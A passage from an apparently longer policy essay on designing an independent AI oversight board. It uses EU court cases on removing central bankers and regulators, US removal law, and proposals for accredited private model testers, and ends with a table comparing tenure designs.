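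The judges asked whether Latvia had "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, without trying to decide whether Rimšēvičs had taken bribes. Latvia's written case contained no such evidence, and neither did the documents it sent after the Court's president asked for them at the hearing. The Court annulled the ban on 26 February 2019, a year and a week after it began. His term was due to end that December, according to BloombergQuint's *ECB Wins Top Court Fight With Latvia Over Ban on Rimsevics*, so he had about ten months left.

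In December 2023 a Latvian court found Rimšēvičs guilty of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). He had denied guilt and could appeal. The Court of Justice had earlier restored him to office because Latvia had shown it no evidence against him. A government that could suspend officials on undisclosed suspicions could also suspend honest ones.

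This procedure depends on evidence, whereas 34 senators can block removal by impeachment for any reason. The procedure's main weakness is delay. Rimšēvičs could not do his job for a year, and an AI oversight board might have to judge a dozen models in that time. Under the rule for the ECB's own executive board, a member stays in office until the Court acts, which is better if the member is honest but worse if the member is selling approvals.

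Small breaches are harder to deal with. Bulgaria's parliament elected Andrey Gurov deputy governor of the central bank in July 2023. He owned 2 per cent of an engineering company and sat on the boards of a golf club and a research institute. He declared the shares and sold them that November, but the anti-corruption commission later found that these interests were incompatible with his post. In July 2024, on the day he submitted his written defence, the bank's council decided there were grounds to remove him, and he had to stop work at once.

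Bulgarian law gives the Supreme Administrative Court fourteen days to rule on such an appeal, but the court instead referred eight questions to the Court of Justice. Gurov's appeal was still undecided after nineteen months when he resigned from the bank in February 2026 and became caretaker Prime Minister, according to BTA's *EU Court Advocate General Issues Opinion on Requirements for Bulgarian National Bank*.

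A month later, Advocate General Emiliou (2026) gave the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion in *MA v Upravitelen savet na Balgarska narodna banka*. Emiliou concluded that EU law allows a country to require officials to declare their shareholdings and to treat a failure to resolve a conflict of interest as a ground for removal. But officials must have adequate time to resolve the conflict, and the law must make clear when that time starts. An AI oversight board would need such a rule, because many qualified members would arrive with shares in AI companies. Without a clear deadline, a hostile government could treat shares held during a member's first weeks in office as a breach.

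*Slaughter* rules out a design in which only a court can remove members of a federal board that enforces rules. A state board or a company's trust could still use that design, and perhaps so could a federal office that only tests models.

### Laws that oblige a government to protect its regulators

European Union law can require a country to protect a regulator, and the country's parliament cannot repeal that law. EU data protection law required each country's supervisor to act with "complete independence". Hungary elected András Jóri as its data protection commissioner in 2008 for six years. At the end of 2011 it closed his office and gave the work to a new authority under somebody else, which ended his term almost three years early. Hungary argued that it was free to reorganise.

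In *Commission v Hungary* (2014) the Court of Justice agreed that a country may redesign its supervisor, but held that it must let the sitting official finish the term, because the threat of early dismissal could lead officials into "prior compliance" with politicians. The relevant EU law contained no rule on dismissal, so the judges derived the protection from the requirement of independence.

The ruling covers a tactic that life tenure may not stop, as the sixteen judges appointed in 1801 found. But the ruling came only five months before Jóri's term would have ended, and it did not put him back in office.

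Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them adequate money, staff and infrastructure, and must report to the European Commission on those resources every two years. The Act sets no minimum term and no limit on the grounds for dismissal, whereas the EU's current data protection law sets both. The Court of Justice could read some protection into the word "independently", as it did with "complete independence" in Jóri's case, but the AI Act's wording is weaker.

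The Commission, rather than national authorities, is the main supervisor of the most capable models. It supervises them through its AI Office, so the people who examine those models work for a political institution.

In the United States, the Constitution is the only comparable law that binds Congress. A state could write an AI oversight board into its own constitution, which would protect the board from the state legislature but not from an overriding federal law.

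### Testers report, politicians decide

Freedman would protect the fact-finding, rather than the officials, from politics. Congress or a regulator would set thresholds for risk. Accredited private testers would measure models against them and report to CAISI, and elected officials would decide whether to fine a company, halt a model or do nothing. The testers would compete, and any that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Virginia and Connecticut have already passed bills to set up independent verification.

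Because Freedman's testers would use no government power, *Slaughter* would not stop their employers from giving them secure jobs. Freedman also expects Congress, the states and the public to be able to act on the same findings, so that no single office could bury a result. He accepts that accreditation could become a rubber stamp. It could also become a means of pressure if CAISI controlled it, because the Commerce Secretary could tell CAISI to drop a tester whose findings annoyed the White House. The testers would need a right to publish without permission, since officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026.

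An anonymous commenter on Freedman's article asks what would make an administration respect a measurement it dislikes. The Commerce Department had just shut off two Anthropic models over one reported jailbreak, and probably would not have waited for private testers to agree. The commenter adds that company auditors have influence because their work is backed by law and liability.

Freedman's plan only partly meets this objection. If testers found a model dangerous, a state such as California could act on the finding even if the White House wanted the model on the market. But no state could lift a federal order blocking a model that the testers had passed. The company could challenge the order in court, with the finding as useful evidence, but a judge might defer to officials who cited national security. Congress could help by requiring the Commerce Secretary to publish reasons for departing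 from a finding, though the Secretary could still depart from it.

Supporters of private testing disagree about whether to tie it to liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed letting companies volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Companies would have a reason to accept strict testers, because they would lose the protection if they left the scheme. But some victims would lose their right to sue.

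*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), rejects any such immunity. ARI would have government examiners do all the testing at first and bring in private testers only when there were enough good ones. In the final phase, two accredited testers would cover each area of risk, one chosen by the company and the other by the government. A marked difference between their reports would trigger a review.

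Companies would pay the testers through a fund run by the regulator, and no tester could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one company. These rules would remove much of the incentive that corrupted credit ratings, although a company could still pick the more lenient tester for its half of the work. ARI models the supervision of testers on the accounting board, whose members the SEC removed after they lost their legal protection. The President might therefore still be able to put pressure on the testers' supervisors, even if the testers were well protected from the companies.

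### Limits on what a board can do

Congress can still regulate how a federal board reaches its decisions. The Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies, such as those for making regulations. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or more than a simple majority. The Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees.

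Suppose an AI oversight board has seven seats, four of them held by the President's party, and needs five votes for any decision. At least one opponent would have to agree, but the President can fire all three. The remaining four members could then make any decision on their own if the law required only a share of the members in office, but they could make none if it still required five votes. Congress should therefore require a fixed number of votes, so that firing the opposition would leave the board unable to act.

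That would deter only a President who wants the board to act. If companies may release models unless the board objects, a President who wants fewer restrictions would be content with a paralysed board. If companies need the board's approval first, paralysis would stop every release, and the companies would press the President to fill the seats. Delay is a problem even without a hostile President. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

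ARI would put a time limit on emergency powers. Named senior officials could halt a model's development or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the government would have had to go to court within three days of its June 2026 order against Anthropic or let the order lapse. The standoff lasted eighteen days. The rule would protect a company even if every official involved served at will, because the judge would have life tenure.

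ARI would also limit how far a regulator could weaken the safety standards. Each update would have to protect the public at least as much as the last, and the regulator could not drop a risk category that Congress had written into the law, such as biological weapons or loss of control. A captured regulator would find it harder to lower the standards but could still enforce them weakly.

The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Comptroller General's office would review each part before then. Gorsuch worries that a President could veto any attempt by Congress to take power back. A fixed end date would ease that worry because the President would need Congress's agreement to keep the scheme.

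A sunset clause would let AI companies end the board by stalling its renewal bill, or bargain for weaker rules in return for supporting renewal, much as drug companies negotiate over the FDA's fees every five years. It would also undercut life tenure, because members would lose their posts if Congress let the board expire.

### Five designs compared

An AI oversight board could combine several of these designs, for example by giving members a single twelve-year term that only a court could end early. The table rates the protection that each design alone would give a federal board. It assumes that members have renewable terms of ordinary length under removal for cause, removal by a court and service at will. After *Slaughter*, members of a new federal board that writes or enforces binding rules would have to serve at will.

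| Pressure or need | Life tenure | Long single term | Removal for cause | Removal by a court | Service at will, with public findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Strong: 34 senators can block it | None, unless the law also limits dismissal | Moderate: a President can look for a pretext | Strong, though a suspended member may wait a year | None, though people would notice a dismissal soon after a finding |
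| Reappointment | Strong | Strong | None | None | None |
| Appointment | Mixed: few vacancies, but the first President's choices last for decades | Moderate: vacancies come on a schedule | Weak: vacancies come often | Weak: vacancies come often | None: the President can replace everyone |
| Budget | None, except perhaps for members' pay | None | None | None | Some, if private testers have other income |
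| Abolition | None | None | None | None | Some, if private testers can carry on |
| Future jobs | Strong for members who mean to stay | Weak, unless members get paid years afterwards | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Access to information | Uncertain: a power to compel inspection might cost members their protection | Uncertain, for the same reason | Uncertain, for the same reason | Uncertain, for the same reason | Strong, if Congress orders companies to open their models |
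| Persuasion | Weak: members may spend decades in contact with the industry | Weak, but contact ends with the term | Weak | Weak | Some: outsiders can challenge the findings |
| Technical accountability | Weak: poor work is not a high crime | Moderate: weak members leave when the term ends | Moderate: "inefficiency" covers poor work but invites abuse | Moderate: a judge must see evidence of unfitness | Mixed: outsiders can check findings, but a President can punish a correct one |
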